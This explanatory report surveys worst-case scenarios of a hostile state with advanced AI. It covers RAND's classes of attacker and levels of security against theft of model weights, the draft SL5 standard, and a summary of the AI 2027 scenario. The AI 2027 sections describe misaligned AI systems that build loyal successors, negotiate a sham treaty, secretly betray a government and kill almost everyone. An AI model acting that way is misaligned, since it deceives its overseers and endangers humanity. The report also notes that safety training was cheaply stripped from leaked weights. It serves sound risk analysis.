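# Advanced AI in the hands of a hostile state: worst-case scenarios, assumed resources and time frames

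## What the question assumes

Some writers on catastrophic risk ask what a hostile state with very large resources could do to other countries if it had the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, how much harm could follow, and how soon. Their published scenarios include the theft of a leading model, an attack that disables another country's infrastructure, a biological weapons programme, a nuclear first strike, and the lasting rule of one state over the rest. All of these scenarios mix evidence about existing systems with conjecture about future ones.

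### Terms

In this literature, a worst case is the most harmful outcome that an author considers possible, rather than the one the author expects. Some detailed worst cases come from people who think them unlikely. A hostile state is a government that would use AI to coerce, attack or subjugate others, and which governments fit that description depends on the author.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability existing at the time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, such as analysis, planning and programming. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts, still called AGI hypothetical in February 2026. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all such work. Some authors set the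 bar higher, such as Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who refer in *AI National Security Scenarios* to AI more capable than all of humanity combined. They were reporting on a March 2025 workshop where a Canadian think tank and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office brought together about thirty security officials, AI researchers and people from the industry.

Recent official American usage has made the term "super intelligence" easy to misread. In September 2026 the US account of a state visit used "super intelligence" where other governments would write "artificial intelligence", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that Beijing respected the choice, according to People's Daily's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). In such documents the phrase means AI in general, not specifically systems that outperform people.

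### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use means using AI to cause harm on purpose. Malfunctions occur when a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. They include loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, arise from wide deployment across society. The hostile-state question belongs to the first group, although Bengio and colleagues add that the groups overlap.

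Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a survey of scenarios for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, counts a catastrophe as misuse if human decisions about the AI were its main cause. ("Transformative" AI is powerful enough to remake economies and societies.) The survey excludes catastrophes that the AI caused by working against its operators. A war can therefore count as misuse even if nobody planned it. In one of Martin's stories, a Russian AI monitoring system malfunctions during a military exercise and sets off a false alarm, NATO strikes first, and the fighting escalates to tactical nuclear weapons. Because an accident starts the war and human decisions continue it, the boundary between misuse and accident is much less clear for armies than for a criminal who wants malware.

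Martin also identifies two assumptions behind misuse scenarios in general. One is that AI advances gradually enough, over years, for human organisations to remain the main actors for a long time. The other is that the AI is obedient enough, or has little enough autonomy, for misuse to be the larger worry. Neither assumption is safe. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat control as an open variable, alongside the speed of progress and the number of developers at the frontier, and the danger depends on it. If one actor has a superintelligence it can control, they fear global tyranny. If two or more actors do, they fear a very fast and destructive war between them. If nobody can control it, the threat is to all of humanity, including the state that built it. A hostile-state scenario therefore assumes, often implicitly, that the state can control its AI.

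### The four links

Every scenario of this kind depends on the same four conditions. First, the state obtains the AI by building, stealing or downloading it. Second, the AI has the capability that the plan requires. Third, the leadership decides to use it. Fourth, the harm reaches a catastrophic scale. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines that scale as something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, though other papers set other thresholds.

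Chin's framework has three steps: a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin classes the capability as only a hazard because the same model can serve medical research. The framework suits a company testing its own product. For a government, how it got the model and why it chose to use it need to be treated as separate steps, because even if a capable model exists, a government may fail to get it or decide not to use it.

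Martin's "2084" scenario illustrates the links. In the first, China invests heavily in AI while accidents, public distrust and bans on large training runs hold back the United States. China then seizes Taiwan in the early 2030s after a six-month war and cuts the United States off from the most advanced chips. The second link is a set of military capabilities: rapid design of new conventional weapons, masses of autonomous weapons, and defences that would probably stop even a large nuclear missile attack. In the third, China's leaders decide that they must act now or lose their chance, perhaps because they expect the West to catch up within a few years. In the fourth, country after country surrenders or falls until a single totalitarian state rules the world.

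Martin gives this story 2 out of 10 for plausibility and 6 out of 10 for severity. Martin thinks the least plausible part is the turn to a war of world conquest that succeeds everywhere. Few rulers of powerful countries have wanted to conquer the world, and one who did would need to be confident of winning a nuclear war. Martin thinks this would take a military lead equal to a century or more of ordinary progress, and that technology spreads too easily for one country to keep such a lead. The severity score is below the maximum because human life would go on and some dissent would survive.

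Martin states that these scores are based on intuition. Respondents to the 2019 expert survey on which the work draws were also unsure of their estimates, rating their confidence at a median of 2 out of 7. The ranking of whole categories is more useful than any single score. Martin judges war the greatest threat, with high severity and moderate plausibility, because new technologies have often done their damage through war. Martin rates totalitarian takeover as severe but implausible, and gradual decay of institutions as plausible but less likely to end in permanent catastrophe.

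A detailed story tends to be improbable because the probabilities of its links multiply. If each of the four links had an even chance once the earlier ones were in place, the whole chain would hold about 6 per cent of the time. But a low figure for "2084" covers only one route, and the probability that some hostile state causes some catastrophe adds up over many routes. The links also depend on one another. A leadership that knows it holds an overwhelming but temporary advantage is more likely to use it, so anyone who estimates the third link from today's balance of power will underestimate the probability of the whole chain.

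### Why states are a separate case

A terrorist cell that wants a weapon of mass destruction usually lacks people who know how to make one. Brookings, an American think tank, has warned that AI tools could help unsophisticated non-state actors develop biological or chemical weapons at an expert level. A large state already has experts, laboratories and money, so it would gain little from help that turns a novice into a competent technician. It would gain more from AI that does work its best people cannot do at all, or cannot do fast enough.

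This distinction is usually described in terms of a floor and a ceiling. AI raises the floor when it helps the least able actors do more, and raises the ceiling when it extends what the most able can achieve. Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) applied the distinction to biology, saying that language models spread knowledge to a wider range of users, while specialised design tools may raise the ceiling for sophisticated actors. The ceiling is what matters for states, but it has the least public evidence. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether harmful capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or mainly enable novices. Studies of uplift (how much AI improves what a person or team could do without it) typically compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet, so they measure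 effects on the floor. Data on what governments do with AI is often classified. The main exception is hacking, where AI companies have published reports of state-linked groups using their models to analyse known software flaws and write code for their tools.

But states are also easier to deter than terrorists, because they have territory, cities and populations to lose, and other states know where these are. This is why Martin emphasizes nuclear retaliation in "2084", and it may partly explain why most nuclear threats have not been carried out. Martin also considers state interest in biological weapons generally low because of their tactical limitations, and worries more about rogue groups. Deterrence might extend to AI itself. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance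 before it could succeed.

However, deterrence acts only on the third link, and only on leaders who believe that retaliation would come. It fails if they think nobody could trace the attack to them, if they think AI has taken away their enemy's means of striking back, or if they do not mind the losses. Much of the worst-case literature is an attempt to describe how one of these conditions might arise.

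### What "unlimited resources" means

No state has unlimited resources. Writers who assume that an adversary does usually mean that the state will fund the project if its leadership wants it. RAND, an American research organisation, defines its highest class of attacker more precisely, as the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The assumption about money is reasonable for training a model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which dozens of governments could afford. Very few countries have produced such a system, so something other than money must be scarce. Bengio and colleagues also list data, specialised labour and large-scale computing power as inputs. Building that computing power can cost far more than developing one system. They mention pledges of $500 billion over four years for a single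 American infrastructure project, OpenAI's Stargate.

Even at that level of spending, a government cannot get results at once. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and in "2084" China has to fight for the ones in Taiwan. New power stations and grid connections take years to build, and Bengio and colleagues list energy and data among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030. Skilled researchers are few, and some will refuse to come at any salary. Secrecy gets harder as spending rises, because a bigger programme has more staff who might talk and larger buildings for satellites to photograph. Being discovered matters a good deal if rivals are prepared to sabotage the programme.

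Martin sorts military technologies by how soon AI could make them more dangerous, and the order has little to do with cost. Cyberattacks and biological weapons come first because AI's contribution to them is mostly software. Autonomous drones, automated command systems and faster weapons research are more than five years away because of delays in development and procurement. Advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and weapons in orbit come last because they face physical and manufacturing barriers. A rich state can shorten these delays, but even the unlimited resources assumed in the question would not eliminate them.

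### Three kinds of date

Discussions of when this might happen confuse three dates: when a capability first exists anywhere, typically inside a leading company; when a given state could have it; and when harm would occur.

Most published dates are estimates of when AI will reach a given capability. Cass-Beggs and da Mota set out five paths for AI up to 2030, from a stall, which they think unlikely, to an exponential rise that ends in superintelligence. They warn that AGI and superintelligence could be as little as one or two years away. Such forecasts do not imply that a particular government will have the system by then, let alone that it will have attacked anyone.

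The gap between the first date and the second depends on how the state gets the AI. If its own laboratories lead the field, there is no gap. If it steals the model, the gap is as long as the theft takes. If the developer publishes the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, the gap closes almost at once, and as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall weights after release. For actors without a laboratory or a spy service, the delay depends largely on price. *AI and Cheap Weapons* calls it "proliferation by default" when weapons-capable AI gets cheaper and more actors can afford it. Its argument concerns non-state groups but applies equally to poor states.

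The third date is the hardest to estimate because it depends on production, deployment and a political decision that may never come. No nuclear power has used its weapons in war since 1945. Harm could also come before AGI if a narrower capability is enough to cause it. Martin sets the baseline for the survey's scenarios ten to twenty years ahead and calls the exact timeline inessential. The early-2030s date of the war over Taiwan in "2084" is therefore a setting for the story and should not be cited as a forecast.

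### Which state is hostile

Most of this literature is American or British, and its adversary is China or, less often, Russia. Martin justifies this choice by arguing that hardly any other authoritarian state could build the lead needed for a war of conquest within the next twenty years. The reasoning is fair, but it assumes that the conqueror must already be an authoritarian state. In another of Martin's scenarios, a Western alliance set up to protect the world from dangerous AI slides into permanent mass surveillance. Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not specify who would impose global tyranny beyond "a single unconstrained actor", which could be a company or a faction within a democratic government.

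Some in China describe the United States as the source of the danger. At a conference in Penang, Malaysia, Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" and of building it into drones and ballistic missiles, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. He presented China's open-source models as a counterweight to American dominance. The Chinese government's line is milder. On 14 September 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry about an American AI company's claim that Chinese AI threatens the United States. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that AI concerns the common welfare of humanity and that all sides should work to keep it open and inclusive, according to 中华网's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益 应推动开放包容发展* (2026). The article's headline also attributes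 to the ministry the view that spreading a narrative of AI threat is in nobody's interest.

These political statements include no scenario or date that an analyst could test. But the four links apply equally to the United States and China, and an observer in Beijing could reasonably think the first link is already complete, since American companies build the strongest models. Gao also said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". If that is policy, an American lead might provoke a conflict regardless of how Washington meant to use it.

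## Stealing a leading AI model: RAND's account of the strongest attacker

A state that trails in AI can take the first step, obtaining the model, by copying someone else's weights. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes of storage and embody most of the computing power, data and research that made the model expensive. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is devoted to this kind of theft and gives figures for the resources a hostile state might use.

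A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor it. The thief can also cheaply remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, reported that his research group had removed the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars.

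### How RAND made its estimates

The researchers interviewed 32 people: six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. They used these interviews and published sources to list 38 ways to steal the weights, in nine categories that range from exploiting software flaws to recruiting employees and, at the extreme, seizing the premises by military force. They included a method if it had worked in the real world, if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them attested to cases that had never become public.

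The experts then helped to score each route, for each class of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). A score is the rough chance that a single operation could carry out that step against an average technology company with only basic protection. A step counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when most of the work remains. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the researchers used a "center of mass" of opinion instead of calculating an average. A 5 for the strongest attacker therefore does not mean that it would almost certainly steal a particular company's model.

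The scores are more useful for comparing attackers. Eight of the 38 routes look infeasible for criminals and lone hackers but feasible for states. A company that has closed every route a criminal could use may still have left these eight open and may never have considered them.

### The five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. Each class has an upper limit on people, time and money.

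| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, insiders | Ten experienced professionals (or an insider with access) | Several months | Up to $1 million |
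| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

OC5 covers operations up to the level of about 1,000 people whose experience and expertise are years ahead of anything public, in fields such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations. They spend years on the operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use infrastructure and access that their state has developed over decades, and state powers such as legal cover and the interception of communications infrastructure. Only the handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest are OC5. The same states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

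If 1,000 people worked for three years, the $1 billion would come to about $333,000 per person per year. That would cover salaries, equipment and bribes, but it would not be enough to build a national intelligence service, which the definition assumes the attacker already has. RAND also notes that, in general, a state that already has the tools pays far less for one more operation than an outsider would pay to start from nothing. A small, rich country could not reach OC5 within a year or two, however much it spent.

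### What states spend

RAND relies on a few indirect figures for the scale of state hacking. American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to documents that reached the Washington Post. The US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and another $2.6 billion for training. A director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on hacking, or 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget. *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk by RAND authors Lahav and Nevo, gives a figure of over 100,000 attackers directly employed by the Chinese state, which they heard from people in the intelligence community.

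If a state spread $1 billion over four years, the annual $250 million would equal about 7 per cent of the American cyber operations budget of 2020, but between a third and two thirds of what North Korea reportedly spends on such operations. A team of 1,000 would be 1 per cent or less of China's reported cyber workforce. The United States and China could therefore easily spare the resources for an OC5 operation, while North Korea would have to give up much of its current cyber activity. These figures are uncertain, though, and the number of hackers a state employs doesn't show how many have skills years ahead of the public field.

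Even the best-equipped states ration their best hacking tools, because a tool that exploits a secret weakness is valuable only while the weakness stays secret, and every use gives defenders a chance to notice and repair it. Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, says a replacement can cost millions of dollars. He concludes that advanced states can compromise almost any target but have to choose their targets carefully. They also ration people. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which analysts attribute to Russia, the intruders gained a foothold in 18,000 organisations and went further in just over 200 of them, about 1 per cent, with a human operator directing each intrusion.

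This scarcity protects most companies most of the time, but it would not protect the developer of the world's best AI model if a government had made that model its top target, as the worst case assumes. The scarcity would also ease if AI systems could find new weaknesses easily.

### What the experts could not agree on

RAND's experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 can do, but agreed much less about OC4 and OC5, the classes that matter here, partly because of secrecy. Many of the national security specialists said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never come to light, so anyone who reasons from detected cases will underestimate the attacker. RAND accepts this argument and thinks it prudent to assume that its own assessments may be too low. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the specialists' testimony, so the numbers for OC5 are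 best read as an informed description of scale, not a record of what any state has spent on stealing an AI model.

### Five levels of protection

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the attacker categories, OC1 to OC5. A system at SL1 can probably stop OC1 attackers, and so on up the scale. SL3 should hold against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and SL4 against most standard operations by leading states. The wording is weaker for SL5, a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

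RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It would mean keeping the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies in use for customers. Everyone who came near the weights would be under supervision. Hardware and software would come from inside the company or from extremely reliable suppliers, and the overall protection would match what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Security takes priority over repairs, so engineers may have to leave a system broken instead of connecting an outside device to fix it.

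The experts disagreed more here than anywhere else. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, SL5 would delay a determined state and raise its costs but not stop it from getting the model.

They also disagreed about how many employees should be able to read the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, gave the case for a small number in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). If a company has 50 employees with full access and is 98 per cent sure of each one, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves nearly a two-in-three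 chance of a leak. This calculation assumes that the employees' decisions are independent and that a 2 per cent doubt about someone equals a 2 per cent chance of theft, which is probably too harsh. Still, small doubts add up quickly, and a state can offer bribes or make threats on a scale that few employees face.

### The first SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's highest security level into draft requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 whose technical side includes about 100 people from AI companies, government security and data centres. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, mainly covers things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips with the right security features, and staff vetting.

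The design puts the weights in small enclaves inside a larger isolated network. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that has passed testing and carries an approved signature. A physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave is supposed to work even if every other defence has failed. At 100 kilobytes a second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take almost four months to leave.

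The same limit also hurts the company, because developers increasingly want to train one model across several sites, and large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make distributed training infeasible. They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. Commercial AI chips also fall short, partly because their makers do not design them to resist physical attack.

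### How long SL5 would take

RAND says in its conclusion only that some of the measures may take years. Ladish gave a more definite figure in February 2024, saying that RAND's earlier interim report had suggested up to five years of research and development. Five years from then would be early 2029. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for nearly the same date. It wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

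Nevo has since proposed a government-led sprint of two to three years. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres would need tens of billions of dollars, some of it public, because companies will not pay for this on their own. A company bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state steals its model, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. Ladish guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget.

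Thiergart was more impatient in *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk from May 2025. She said that, because of the pace of AI, the work needed to happen within one to two years and the industry was probably about three years late. The draft standard is written mainly for a company that is close to fully automating its own AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If both dates hold, the first models worth an OC5 operation will arrive at about the same time as the first defences against one, and any delay to the defences will leave the models exposed.

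### Where companies stand in 2026

Companies do not publish their security levels, so the figures are estimates by informed outsiders. Ladish placed most leading laboratories between SL2 and SL3 in early 2024. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. By 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. That is progress of at most one level in two years, on the easier part of the scale. At SL3, the companies would be able to resist criminals but not a serious effort by a state.

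The companies do not promise much more in their published plans. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its models against states, and doubted that Anthropic was on course to do so in time. Google DeepMind planned for SL4 at most, and only for AI that could automate AI research. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that five major developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

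### Known thefts and leaks

In no publicly known case has a government copied a frontier model's weights. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and neither leak involved a state attack. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through an outside contractor's access. Using a model without permission is less serious than stealing its weights, but the group did this with far fewer resources than a state has.

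The cases linked to China are not clear examples of a state stealing a model. Thiergart described a Chinese engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design, but she did not say that a government sent him. In early 2025 OpenAI claimed that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI's public interface to build an imitation of its model, which is different from stealing the model itself.

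Other industries offer better evidence of what states can do. Chinese hackers stole many of the designs for the American F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property had cost more than $50 billion, by starting with less secure contractors and working inwards. They also stole 22 million personnel records from the US government. The owners had strong reasons to protect both. Ladish expects that some state has already stolen model weights, but that the models have so far been too weak for it to matter. This is a guess, but a reasonable one given the F-35 theft.

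### Stealing methods instead of models

A state can also steal the know-how behind a model. RAND left this out of *Securing AI Model Weights* but covered it in a follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. For that report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts and listed 44 routes by which such knowledge could leak. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in conversation. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who talk too much. At the highest level of protection, researchers would not work remotely, would face travel restrictions and might live on site.

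Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A state that stole the methods behind two years of such progress, or three halvings, could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. But it would still have to train the model with its own chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore distinguish the immediate capability that weights provide from the capacity to build one model after another. A state in a hurry would prefer the weights, but one that had the chips and was planning for a decade might do better with the methods.

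### What $1 billion buys

RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so the $1 billion ceiling for one OC5 operation would have paid for almost thirteen training runs of GPT-4 or five of Gemini Ultra. Costs have risen since, but at the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues estimate, $1 billion would still cover between one and ten runs. A government that only wanted to avoid the cost of training would have little reason to spend so much on theft.

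However, the final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final run for its V3 model, a figure that excludes earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much, though the servers also do other work. A thief avoids the failed experiments and the years they took. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage, which would help even a state with ample money because it could not otherwise buy that time.

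$1 billion is small compared with the industry's computing plans. Stargate's planned $500 billion over four years is about $340 million a day, so three days of that spending would pay for the whole operation. The defender is also at a disadvantage if protecting the weights at SL5 costs tens of billions of dollars and the attack costs at most $1 billion, although the same data centre would protect many models against many attackers.

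### Stolen weights still need chips

A thief needs chips to run stolen weights, so the supply of chips limits what the thief can do with them. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A one-terabyte model would need at least 13 H100s just to hold the weights, and in practice 16, since the chips usually come in servers of eight. A state with 10,000 spare H100s could run about 625 copies, and one with 100,000 could run about 6,250. The number would be lower for a larger model and higher with newer chips. Each copy can work on many requests at once, so there could be more tasks under way than copies running.

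Running costs are a minor obstacle by comparison. In 2024 RAND estimated them at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. At half a cent, $1 million pays for 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. Newer models may cost more to run, but a government that had the chips could easily afford it.

How much a stolen model helps the thief depends on its use. For a single secret project, such as planning a campaign or solving a particular technical problem, a few hundred copies might be enough, and the thief would be nearly as well placed as the developer. For work that depends on total machine labour, such as automating a whole research programme or much of an economy, the side with more chips stays ahead even when both have the same model. The thief also has to divide its chips between running the stolen model and training a successor, and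 the stolen model goes out of date. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that this matters in a long competition between countries, but is not reassuring if someone can use the model to do something terrible now.

### Theft compared with the other routes

A state that trains its own model has the most control over it and keeps the skills to build the next one, but it also needs the most chips and researchers. DeepSeek showed that this can take fewer resources than many expected. Its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget.

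A state can download open weights for free in hours or days, without having to defeat any level of security. But it can get only the models that developers choose to publish, and its rivals can download the same ones, so it gains no lead over anyone else who has chips. The forecasts in *AI 2027* bear on how far published models trail the best closed ones.

Imitation, or distillation, is a middle option. The state sends many questions to a model through its public interface and trains its own model on the answers. It does not have to break in, but it needs a reasonably good model to start from and the chips to train it. The developer may notice the traffic and cut it off. The copy also learns only from the answers, so it may miss abilities that nobody thought to ask about.

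The strongest reason for a state to steal a model is that it cannot download or imitate one that the developer never releases. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from work inside the companies, especially AI research, and less from serving customers. If so, the best model may be one that outsiders cannot use, and a state that has not built an equally good one would have to steal it. A state that has caught up might prefer to damage its rival's model or training run. Thiergart argues that the incentive for sabotage rises steeply once AI is doing much of the research, because even a short interruption could then put one side permanently behind.

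This account does not apply to a government whose own companies lead the field. RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief, and warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their model weights in countries where the intelligence services operate against domestic targets. A government could also order a company in its own country to hand over its model.

A foreign state can target an AI company before the company has built a dangerous model. An OC5 operation that takes years would finish too late if it began only when the model appeared. If the state began years ago and still has access, it could obtain a new capability in the time it takes to copy a file after that capability first exists.

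## AI 2027: a scenario with a date for every step

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which Chinese spies who have worked inside the leading American AI company for years steal its best model in February 2027. Published in April 2025, it runs month by month to the end of 2027 and then in longer steps to 2030 and beyond. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Eli Lifland is a forecaster at the top of a RAND forecasting leaderboard, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. They drew on past trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

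### From mobilisation to theft

The leading company in the story is a fictional American firm, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It gets its chips by smuggling them, buying older ones and making its own, which are about three years behind the best from Taiwan. DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months. The Chinese leader, who had distrusted software companies, commits the state to AI and begins to nationalise the research. Over the next year the best researchers join a single collective under DeepCent. More than 80 per cent of the country's new AI chips go to a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, where the researchers will eventually live.

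In the scenario, the world's active AI computing power in 2026 is worth $1 trillion, and OpenBrain's share is worth $200 billion. China, the hostile state, is short of chips, but at the same rate its 12 per cent share would still be worth about $120 billion, or 120 times RAND's budget ceiling for a single OC5 operation.

China's intelligence services believe they may be able to steal a model's weights only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They therefore have to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research, and in February it shows the model to the US government. The Chinese leadership then orders the theft. OpenBrain's security is at SL3, and the theft succeeds, although the company detects it.

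The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little damage, because China has cut its main data centres off from outside networks and already has 40 per cent of its AI computing power in the zone. Russia tries to steal the same model but fails because it started too late and infiltrated the wrong places. It gets some algorithmic secrets, but they are of little use without a large AI project.

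### What the stolen model is worth

DeepCent still has to get Agent-2 running efficiently on its own chips, and OpenBrain does not wait for it.

| Date in the story | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Agent-1 is already speeding up OpenBrain's research | 12% of world AI computing power; six months behind; nationalisation begins |
| February 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic research | Steals Agent-2 |
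| March 2027 | Agent-3 outdoes the best human programmers; research runs at 4 times the old pace | Adapts Agent-2 to its own chips |
| August 2027 | AI outdoes the best human AI researchers; 25 times the old pace; OpenBrain has 20% of world computing power and all US companies 70% | 10% of world computing power; two months behind; 10 times the old pace |
| December 2027 (if the race continues) | Superintelligence | About three months behind in November |

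By August 2027, China is further behind than before, even though its lag has shrunk from six months to two, because each month now contains far more research. When AI roughly doubles the pace of research, six months of OpenBrain's work equals about a year at the old pace. At 10 to 25 times the old pace, two months equal between 20 months and four years. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute China's growing lag mainly to its lack of computing power. The theft brings it near parity for a few weeks, and then OpenBrain pulls ahead because it has more chips.

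Both governments consider force. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Neither attack happens in the story.

### What becomes of the two states

In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. A whistleblower tells the press in October. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the model, and the story has two endings, depending on how the committee votes.

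In the race ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to it, and the United States has superintelligence by December 2027. In 2028 the United States and China hand their arms industries to AI. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems arrange a sham peace treaty that replaces both systems with a single AI serving their joint interests. In mid-2030 this AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and neither state survives.

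In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the same committee votes 6 to 4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and returns to weaker models whose reasoning people can read. It loses its lead, and by December 2027 the two countries have AI of similar ability. But the president has by then forced the other American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share from 20 to 50 per cent of the world total, five times China's. With this advantage, the United States wins the contest. It has superintelligence in April 2028, and in July the two countries agree to a treaty that their AI systems have negotiated. China's AI, which is misaligned, has secretly betrayed its own government. Around 2030 it sabotages the suppression of pro-democracy protests, a bloodless coup ends Communist Party rule, and countries join a world government under "obvious U.S. control".

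China never wins in either ending, and it never uses the stolen model for a devastating attack. The deaths in the race ending occur because states cannot control their AI. In the slowdown ending, the American government uses AI to subjugate another, and Kokotajlo and colleagues do not endorse many of its choices. *AI 2027* gives dates for when a rival state might have an American frontier model (February 2027) and when superintelligence arrives (December 2027 or April 2028), but it does not forecast when a hostile state would do catastrophic harm.

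### How the authors arrived at the dates

AI 2027 bases its date for a superhuman coder, March 2027, on the trend in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this length by the time a skilled person needs for the task. This "time horizon" doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from 2024 onwards. If the trend kept accelerating, by March 2027 AI could complete tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80 per cent reliability.

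The forecast depends heavily on how much the doublings speed up. Suppose a system can manage one-hour tasks. A working year of about 2,000 hours is eleven doublings away, which takes 44 months at a steady four months each. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the total falls to 27 months. The two curves look much alike at first, so early data cannot show which is right. AI 2027 also had to estimate how much harder real work at an AI company is than METR's tasks, and the time horizon a superhuman coder would need was uncertain.

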